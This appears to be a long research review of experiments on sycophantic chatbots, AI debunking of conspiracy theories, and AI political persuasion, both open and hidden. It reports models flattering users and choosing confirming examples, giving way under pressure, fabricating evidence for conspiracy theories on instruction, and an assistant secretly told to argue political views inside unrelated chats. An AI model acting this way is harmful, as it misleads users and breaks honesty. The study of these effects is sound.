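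When the parents expect a slant of 10 minutes and the AI slants its advice by 10, both work out its true estimate of 40 minutes, and the gap between their views halves. If the AI slants its advice by 25 minutes instead, it misleads them by only the 15 minutes they did not expect, and the advice still brings them slightly closer together. The gap widens only when the unexpected part of the slant is more than half the original gap, which here means more than 20 minutes. In general, the gap changes by w × (2 × unexpected slant − original gap).

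In the model, sycophancy can still harm users who understand it. If the slant varies unpredictably from one answer to the next, users cannot correct for it exactly, so a sensible user gives all of the advice less weight. The parents would then learn less than they would from a frank adviser with the same knowledge.

Conlon and Schwardmann built the model to explain results they already had, so its fit with those results is weak evidence for it. The model also predicts that people with less experience of AI will underestimate the slant and converge less. People who used AI at least weekly did converge more than those who used it less often. This is encouraging, but frequent users differ from others in many ways, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask participants how much flattery they expected.

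Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have been less wary. They often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", about as often as other participants said this of the critical one. In the experiment that varied the label, a sycophantic reply also had a larger effect on people who thought its source was objective. In the model's terms, these people expected too little slant. Users may be better at discounting flattery about an investment than flattery about themselves, but no study has tested this directly.

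### Examples chosen to fit a guess

A chatbot can mislead people through its choice of examples, even if it never praises them or says anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sequences. Most people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested it with sequences such as 8-10-12. The real rule was "increasing numbers", so these sequences fitted it too, and people grew attached to a rule that was too narrow.

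The puzzle became a standard illustration of confirmation bias. Testing cases that fit one's guess is often sensible, but it fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule, because every test then comes back positive. Batista and Griffiths studied what happens when an AI chooses examples to fit the user's guess. Their hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even.

Suppose a user sees 2-4-6 and considers two rules, "even numbers going up by two" and "any three even numbers". She thinks the first is 60% likely and tells the AI so. It replies with another valid sequence, 8-10-12. How much should this change her mind?

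If the numbers go up to 20, 8 sequences fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second, counting those that repeat a number. Suppose she believes that the AI picked its example at random from the sequences that fit the hidden rule. The chance of seeing 8-10-12 would then be 1 in 8 under the first rule and 1 in 1,000 under the second, which makes the example 125 times as likely under her favoured rule. Her odds on that rule rise from 1.5 to 1 (60:40) to 187.5 to 1, so she becomes more than 99% sure of the wrong rule.

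But the AI chose 8-10-12 because she had mentioned going up by two. It would have shown her the same sequence whichever rule was true, so it gave her no evidence and she should have stayed at 60%. A random valid sequence, such as 14-4-10, would have ruled out her guess.

She updates her beliefs correctly, without confirmation bias, but from a false assumption about where the example came from. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if many such users each state a guess and receive an example that fits it, their beliefs on average stay exactly where the original evidence put them, but each user becomes surer of her own guess. Conlon and Schwardmann's users are just as rational but know about the AI's slant, so in this puzzle they would ignore the example. The main difference between the two analyses is whether users realise what the AI is doing.

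In the experiment, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated how likely their guess was to be right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sequences, and they made a new guess and rating after each. The researchers varied how the AI chose these sequences.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
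| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary model) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary model had much the same effect as the model instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as people who used the ordinary model. Most people who saw random sequences still failed, but they lost much of their confidence, as they should have after seeing evidence that their guess was wrong.

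In a fifth group, the AI had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but none about choosing examples. About 12% of this group found the rule, no worse than the 6% who found it with the ordinary model. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that flattery matters less than the selection of arguments.

The experiment compared only versions of an AI, so it cannot show whether a human helper would have chosen better examples. People might well choose similar ones, given how they behave in Wason's original puzzle. Also, 16% of the people who saw random sequences dropped out before the final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones, which makes the difference in confidence less exact. Results from a five-minute abstract puzzle may also apply poorly to beliefs that people care about, or to the delusions that some users have developed over days of conversation.

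### Political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) tested political views, where prior beliefs are stronger, by having people discuss four polarising issues with chatbots. According to Batista and Griffiths, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme and more certain views. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterwards. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the study, while chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes shifted them.

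A later experiment found even less movement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 Americans talk to GPT-5.4-mini about content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. An "objective" version of the model was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful. Two sycophantic versions were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and an ordinary version had no special instructions.

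People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. The clearest difference was in confidence, which fell in 14% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 4% of those with the ordinary one, though the evidence for an overall difference weakened once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. As with quarrels, an agreeable chatbot seems to spare people doubts they might otherwise have had. But the study had about fifty people using each version and none going without a chatbot, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions.

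### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people who were asked what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more than any other value. Their own results suggest that people do not always enjoy an AI built to be truthful. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective chatbot 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. They also found the objective chatbot less respectful, despite its instructions.

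Yet the objective version was the most reliable of the four. Naveed and Fain first tested the versions on general-knowledge questions, and each got 53 to 54% right. In a second test with different questions, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. After this pressure, the objective version was right on 82% of the questions, the ordinary one on 60% and the strongly sycophantic one on 9%. The versions had similar general knowledge but differed in how readily they gave way. The people who rated the versions did not see these tests, so the ratings do not show that anyone knowingly preferred wrong answers.

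Cheng and colleagues also found that participants preferred agreement. They rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher than that of critical ones, and after the live chats they were 13% more willing to use the same chatbot again. This preference is unsurprising, since the critical replies told participants that they were in the wrong.

However, participants did not rate chatbots more highly for agreeing more than usual. In Naveed and Fain's study, neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary chatbot on respect, satisfaction or trust. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points out of 5 for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a choice that had real consequences for a few of them. These differences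 are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but the results rule out a strong preference for more flattery than current models already provide.

All three studies are consistent with people preferring a chatbot that agrees with them more, up to roughly the level of today's chatbots, after which more agreement makes little difference. If so, a developer who relied on users' ratings would have little reason to make a model more sycophantic and some reason not to make it less so. But people who rate a model after a few minutes may want something different later, for instance if they lose a friend because they never apologized.

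People also seem to seek AI advice less on moral decisions, where flattery would worry researchers most. When Conlon and Schwardmann let participants say which decisions they would like to discuss with a chatbot, they chose moral decisions less often, and complex problems and ones with a correct answer more often. Those who asked for a chatbot converged no less than the others. But these were decisions in an experiment, and someone who turns to a chatbot after a quarrel may want support more than an answer.

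It is also unclear what people dislike about a frank AI. Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot differed from the ordinary one in manner as well as in how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) in which agreement without flattery increased trust, which suggests that agreement itself has some appeal. If so, a gentler tone would recover only part of the approval that an AI loses by disagreeing.

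## How conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret work of powerful people. Many psychologists thought that people believe these theories to meet needs, such as feeling in control or belonging to a group, so counterevidence would hardly change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had rarely met good counterevidence to their own reasons. A language model could supply that evidence because it can draw on information about almost every theory and respond to whatever a person brings up.

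### The original experiment

In the first of two main experiments, 774 Americans described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who gave a rating of at least 50. For the treatment group, the researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating and instructed it to argue against the theory. The model and the participant then exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The control group talked to the same model about firefighters, American medical care, or cats and dogs, so the experiment compared discussing the theory with the AI to not discussing it with anyone. Everyone rated the sentence again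 immediately afterwards, and the researchers asked for new ratings ten days and two months later.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The often-quoted figure of 20% is the fall in average confidence relative to its starting level. This fall was 21% in the first experiment and 19% in the second. Someone whose confidence dropped by 20%, from 80 to 64, would still think the theory more likely true than false, so the figure is not the share of believers who gave up their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

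Average belief in the treatment group was almost the same two months later as right after the conversation. Even if the 14% of people who did not return had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell, by about 3 points. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the AI's messages as true and the other as misleading.

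In June 2026, the journal Science warned readers about errors in the study, which it had published. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the paper and its analysis code applied the screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and approximate size, but Science was still evaluating them when it issued the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

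### The same model as an AI and as an expert

People might have changed their minds because they see an AI as impartial, or because admitting a mistake to a machine is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people who talked to GPT-4o. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert", and gave both groups an interface that could plausibly have connected them to a person. About half of the participants discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Calling the partner an expert instead of an AI made no significant difference, and neither did instructing the model to write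 more like a person.

The word "expert" implied that the partner was human but did not say so. In their comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Dropout was high, at 48% in the expert group and 43% in the AI group, but the result also held when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief.

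The experiment shows that the AI label was not needed for the effect, but not that a person would have done as well, because GPT-4o wrote every message. Boissin and colleagues think that a human expert with the same facts and calm manner would be equally persuasive, but doubt that many people could assemble those facts for any theory a stranger might name. No experiment here has compared the AI with human debunkers.

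A later experiment did find that labeling the chatbot as an AI or a human affects how much it changes people's beliefs. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 554 British and American participants talked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about COVID-19 conspiracy theories or, as a control, the fire service. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when the debunking model was labeled as an AI and by 13.8 when it was introduced as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. This counts against the idea that people defer to machines. Participants thought the supposed human was more neutral, which may explain part of the gap.

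The researchers suggest that people are warier of AI about health, or have become warier of it in general. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This may have left unusually trusting people in the human-label group, while the researchers had no reason to remove similarly suspicious people from the AI-label group.

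A source can also lose influence if people think it is partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found this for ChatGPT when it argued for economists' consensus views. So the finding that an AI does as well when it is labeled as human doesn't mean people ignore the source altogether.

### Removing one feature at a time

If the label does not explain the effect, the conversation might, since the AI is patient, polite and attentive as well as informed. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which features of the original procedure the effect depended on by changing one at a time. In the first experiment, 1,290 participants talked to GPT-4.

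| Change to the procedure | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 points |
| The AI was to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 points |
| The AI was to keep its messages short | 13.8 points |
| People knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| People thought they were taking part in a debate | 11.9 points |
| The AI was to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

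Only the last change, removing evidence, clearly weakened the effect, by about two-thirds. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about thirteen in the other versions.

The best evidence against the idea that people changed their minds because they felt understood comes from comparing two of these versions with the original. When the AI was told only to inform people, its opening messages contained much less rapport-building than the original ones (by 1.4 standard deviations) but about as much evidence, and belief fell just as far. When it was told not to use evidence, it built as much rapport as in the original, but belief fell far less.

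The short messages contained half as many words and a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss in effectiveness. Facts that answer a person's own reasons may matter more than the number of facts.

A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and 1.4 in the control group, which had a conversation about something else. After subtracting the control group's drop, the single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to just over 100%. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require a back-and-forth conversation, although conversation may add something.

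People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs somewhat more. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point on a seven-point trust scale was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. Even people with fairly low trust changed their beliefs by about 11 points more than the control group.

These tests could have missed smaller contributions. The first experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so rapport or a neutral image might still account for a few points. The version without evidence removed several things at once, including facts, sources and precision, and replaced them with emotional appeals. Some participants may have found those appeals irritating, which would make the comparison exaggerate how much the evidence contributed.

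Evidence is probably the main reason an AI's arguments against a conspiracy theory work, but two other studies suggest it may not be the only way to make people doubt one. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024) found that a chatbot could weaken conspiracy beliefs by prompting people to reflect on their own uncertainties. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), an AI talked to Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Arguments tailored to their values worked as well as those tailored to their information, though the AI checked the facts in both versions.

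### When there are few facts

Evidence should reduce conspiracy beliefs less just after an event, when little evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested this in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attack had been staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. The study compared 789 Americans who discussed their theory with an AI, read a fact sheet, or talked to an AI about something else. Discussing the theory reduced belief relative to the other two conditions (d = 0.38), but the effect was smaller than in the original experiments (d = 1.15 and 0.79).

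An analysis of the AI's language attributed the change both to factual rebuttal and to the AI's encouragement of critical thinking and caution. This fits the evidence account, because when nobody yet knows what happened, pointing that out is a reasonable argument. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had discussed the first attempt with the AI were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the second.

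That suggests people learned something more general than a set of facts. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations did not make people better at telling true claims from false ones on their own. The two events were very similar, so people may have carried over a specific lesson about attacks on Trump.

### Antisemitic theories and the wish to please researchers

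In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested a harder case, beliefs that are centuries old and tied to prejudice. They recruited 1,224 Americans who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief by 13.1 points more than a control conversation about working from home. The effect was weaker among people who believed the most antisemitic theories.

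The experiment also tested for demand effects, a concern for this whole line of research. Participants can easily guess that the researchers want them to change their minds, and may lower their ratings to oblige. Rabb and colleagues told a third group only that the AI had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory, which made the desired answer obvious but gave no reasons for it. The conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than this message did, so at most a small part of the effect seems to come from knowing what the researchers want.

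However, the message was much shorter than a conversation, and people might feel more obliged to give in to someone who has argued politely with them for several minutes. *Just the Facts* makes this less likely, because the AI that gave no evidence disagreed just as openly and exchanged as many messages, yet had little effect. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not increase the effect either.

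The change was less durable than in the 2024 study. In the group that discussed its theories, average belief was 82 before the conversation, 67 right after it and 70 about five weeks later. But belief in the control group also fell, so the conversation caused only part of the lasting drop. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect remained.

They also asked how favourably participants viewed Jews, which reflects people's values more directly than a belief about who controls world events does. The conversation made no significant difference across the whole sample, but among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, it raised favourability by 7 points out of 100 relative to the control group. Five weeks later, a direct comparison of the groups no longer found a significant difference, though there may have been too few people to detect one.

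### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

How much an AI helps people by persuading them with evidence depends on the quality of that evidence. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. Every participant had one of these conversations, so the study compares the two versions of the AI with each other rather than with no conversation. In the last experiment, the instructions allowed four recent models to invent evidence, and three of them usually complied.

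| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82% |

On average, the three models raised or lowered people's belief by about 20 points. These shifts are larger than those in the 2024 study, but the two studies are hard to compare because participants here started with belief ratings between 25 and 75 and had no firm view. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, which lowered people's belief by 14 points.

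Claude made the fewest false claims of the three models and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to show a pattern, but an earlier experiment in the series confirmed that AI can raise belief in conspiracy theories without lying. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, it failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because the facts it set out led it to argue against the theory. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It picked out suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them, much as the AI in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle misled people with true examples. The instruction to be accurate did not weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories.

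These results narrow the evidence account. People respond to relevant, specific claims that look like evidence, and they have little chance to check those claims during a conversation. Whether their beliefs become more accurate depends largely on what the developer has trained or instructed the model to do.

Researchers don't know how long such false beliefs last because, for ethical reasons, they corrected them within minutes. Participants read a warning that the AI might have fabricated its claims, and then a second AI, which could see the whole conversation, rebutted those claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell below its starting level. In the last experiment, people whom the AI had argued out of a theory still doubted it after a similar follow-up conversation. This is an encouraging sign that true arguments stand up better to scrutiny, but people misled by an AI outside an experiment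 would rarely be corrected so quickly and thoroughly.

The difference was clearer in what people were willing to say in public. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After the AI argued for the theory, the share who would post supporting it rose by at most 9 points with any model. People may be more careful about repeating a doubtful claim than about privately believing it. However, nobody actually published these posts.

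### Who would have the conversation

Nearly all the participants in these studies were Americans who take online surveys for money. They did not seek out a chatbot to test their beliefs, and those in *Just the Facts* signed up without knowing the study was about conspiracy theories. This makes them more representative than volunteers for a debunking service would be. But they were more educated and less religious than Americans as a whole, and few had probably organised their lives around a theory. The most common topic in the 2024 study was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which has little bearing on most people's lives today.

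The effect shrinks as beliefs become more central to a person but does not disappear. Among people in the 2024 study who rated their theory as extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points, about a third of the average drop in the first experiment.

Persuading entrenched believers to talk to a debunking chatbot may be harder than changing their minds once they do. Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many would choose to talk to one. They later put such a chatbot online for anyone to use, and *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) found that its visitors came from the part of the population least associated with conspiracy theories. A believer who opens an ordinary chatbot may instead ask it to help build the case for the theory.

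## Political opinions under open persuasion, hidden persuasion and writing suggestions

Evidence can count heavily against a conspiracy theory, but it seldom settles a political question, because political opinions also depend on what people want. Two people can agree about what a policy would cost and still disagree about whether to adopt it. An AI can influence political opinions by arguing openly, by slipping arguments into conversations about something else, or by suggesting words while a person writes. Experiments on these methods have had very different results, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether people were already thinking about the issue when the AI made its case.

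### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied open persuasion with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the models moved opinions by about 9 points.

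Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those told only to persuade. Tailoring the arguments to a person's attitudes and background added less than half a point on average.

A model's later training mattered more than its size. Ten times as much computing power in initial training was associated with 1.6 points more opinion change, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose the best of at least twelve candidate replies. Training from human feedback uses the same kind of model to predict approval and retrain the chatbot, but here it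 only selected replies. This selection raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so building a persuasive chatbot doesn't require the resources of a leading AI company.

Greater persuasiveness usually came with less accuracy. Across the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, with about 30% of claims inaccurate.

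The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its effect on people's opinions did not grow, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about how much conversation itself adds. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 52% more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had a much larger sample, but their conversations also had room for more arguments than a 200-word message. In those experiments, a single message still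 had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, not far from the 79% that Costello and colleagues estimated for conspiracy beliefs.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

None of this shows whether a person could persuade people as well as AI does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing AI with people who had good reasons to try hard. In three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100 and then exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. On arrival, a program randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a non-political control conversation with ChatGPT. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information.

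The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The comparison therefore mostly reflects what each partner wrote and how quickly, though participants could still guess which kind of partner they had.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debating champions. The researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people to find talented amateurs, and invited roughly the best tenth. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters themselves chose the ten proposals they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

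| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Change in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | No preparation; £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research; the same prizes | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
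| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool; the same prizes | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues; £140 an hour and the same prizes | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's opinion. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but they became just 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

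Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, since averages could hide a few people who matched the AI. None of the 275 people was more persuasive than the AI. The best of them, a coached debater, moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

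A fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a non-political conversation. The donations were real, but people may be more careful with larger sums that they have not just received.

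The contest's format favored the AI. The conversations were text-only and between strangers, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a canvasser's voice and presence or a friend's advice. The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared passages or begin typing before their partner had replied. These rules stopped them from using AI-written text but probably slowed them down.

### Why the AI won

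Speed appears to explain most of the AI's advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested a restricted AI that waited about 92 seconds and averaged 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of less than 2 points either way.

They suggest that writing faster helps because it lets the AI make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. On 100-point scales, restricting the AI also lowered participants' ratings by about 12 points for its arguments and for how much they had learned, and by 7 points for how well it had understood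 them.

The debaters' results suggest that the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. If 1.6 extra claims amounted to an increase of 54%, the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation. They did as well as the restricted AI, which made twelve, so each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive. The restriction also changed the length and speed of the AI's replies as well as the number of claims. Long, immediate replies may work partly because they leave people little time to think of objections, a possibility the researchers also raise.

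Accuracy seems to have mattered little to participants. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). People who argue with a fast and well-informed AI therefore cannot rely on noticing its errors.

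### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and users noticed at once. A company that wanted to influence opinion could give its chatbot subtler instructions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this would work.

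The researchers built a general-purpose assistant running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups kept using the ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

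The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on the five-point answer scale) compared with people who had used the ordinary assistant. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (0.49 points), about ten times as much.

To illustrate the effects, Velez and colleagues treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary referendum. The hidden arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 21-point shift is larger than the average change in opinion, equivalent to about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, because a small step from "neutral" to "support" counted as a whole vote. The 1-point estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from nearly 4 points in the intended direction to almost 2 points in the other.

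Users whose assistant had the secret instruction were slightly more likely to say that it felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it and used it about as much as the others did. A company might therefore lose little business through such mild persuasion, though it would probably lose more if it pushed harder.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

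The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to everyone's version of the assistant. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned, and some of the mentions people did see did not argue for the intended side.

Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the chance of receiving at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who received such an argument, its estimated effect on them was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.51). That is about twice the average effect across the whole group, but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

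Timing explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation minutes after it ended, whereas some people had seen their last hidden argument weeks earlier. Among people who, in the final 24 hours, had given the assistant an opening to mention basic income, the same calculation gives an effect of 0.14. These people chose their own topics, so they may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income had faded at that rate, it would still have been about four times that of the hidden arguments.

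The choice of basic income as the topic probably doesn't explain the result. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans hold firm views about it, and in an earlier test, one openly persuasive conversation with the same models changed opinions on it by 0.56 to 0.82 standard deviations. Other topics would have given the assistant fewer opportunities, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, but immigration in only 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

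Hidden arguments could still change opinions. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had secretly told either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income.

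The best remaining explanation is that people gave the hidden persuasion little attention. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared while people were busy with something else. Someone planning a household budget may barely notice a passing remark about government policy. More remarks did not seem to help either. People whose earlier conversations had suggested the most opportunities to mention basic income received 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Both numbers are small, so this does not show what twenty or fifty mentions would do.

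The measured effect of the open conversation may also be too large, because its purpose was obvious and some people may have changed their answers to please the researchers. The experiment did not test for this, but Rabb and colleagues found that wanting to please the researchers explained at most a small part of the effect of conversations about antisemitic conspiracy theories.

### Suggestions while people write

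An assistant that completes people's sentences can offer an opinion right away, because the writer has already chosen the subject. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad.

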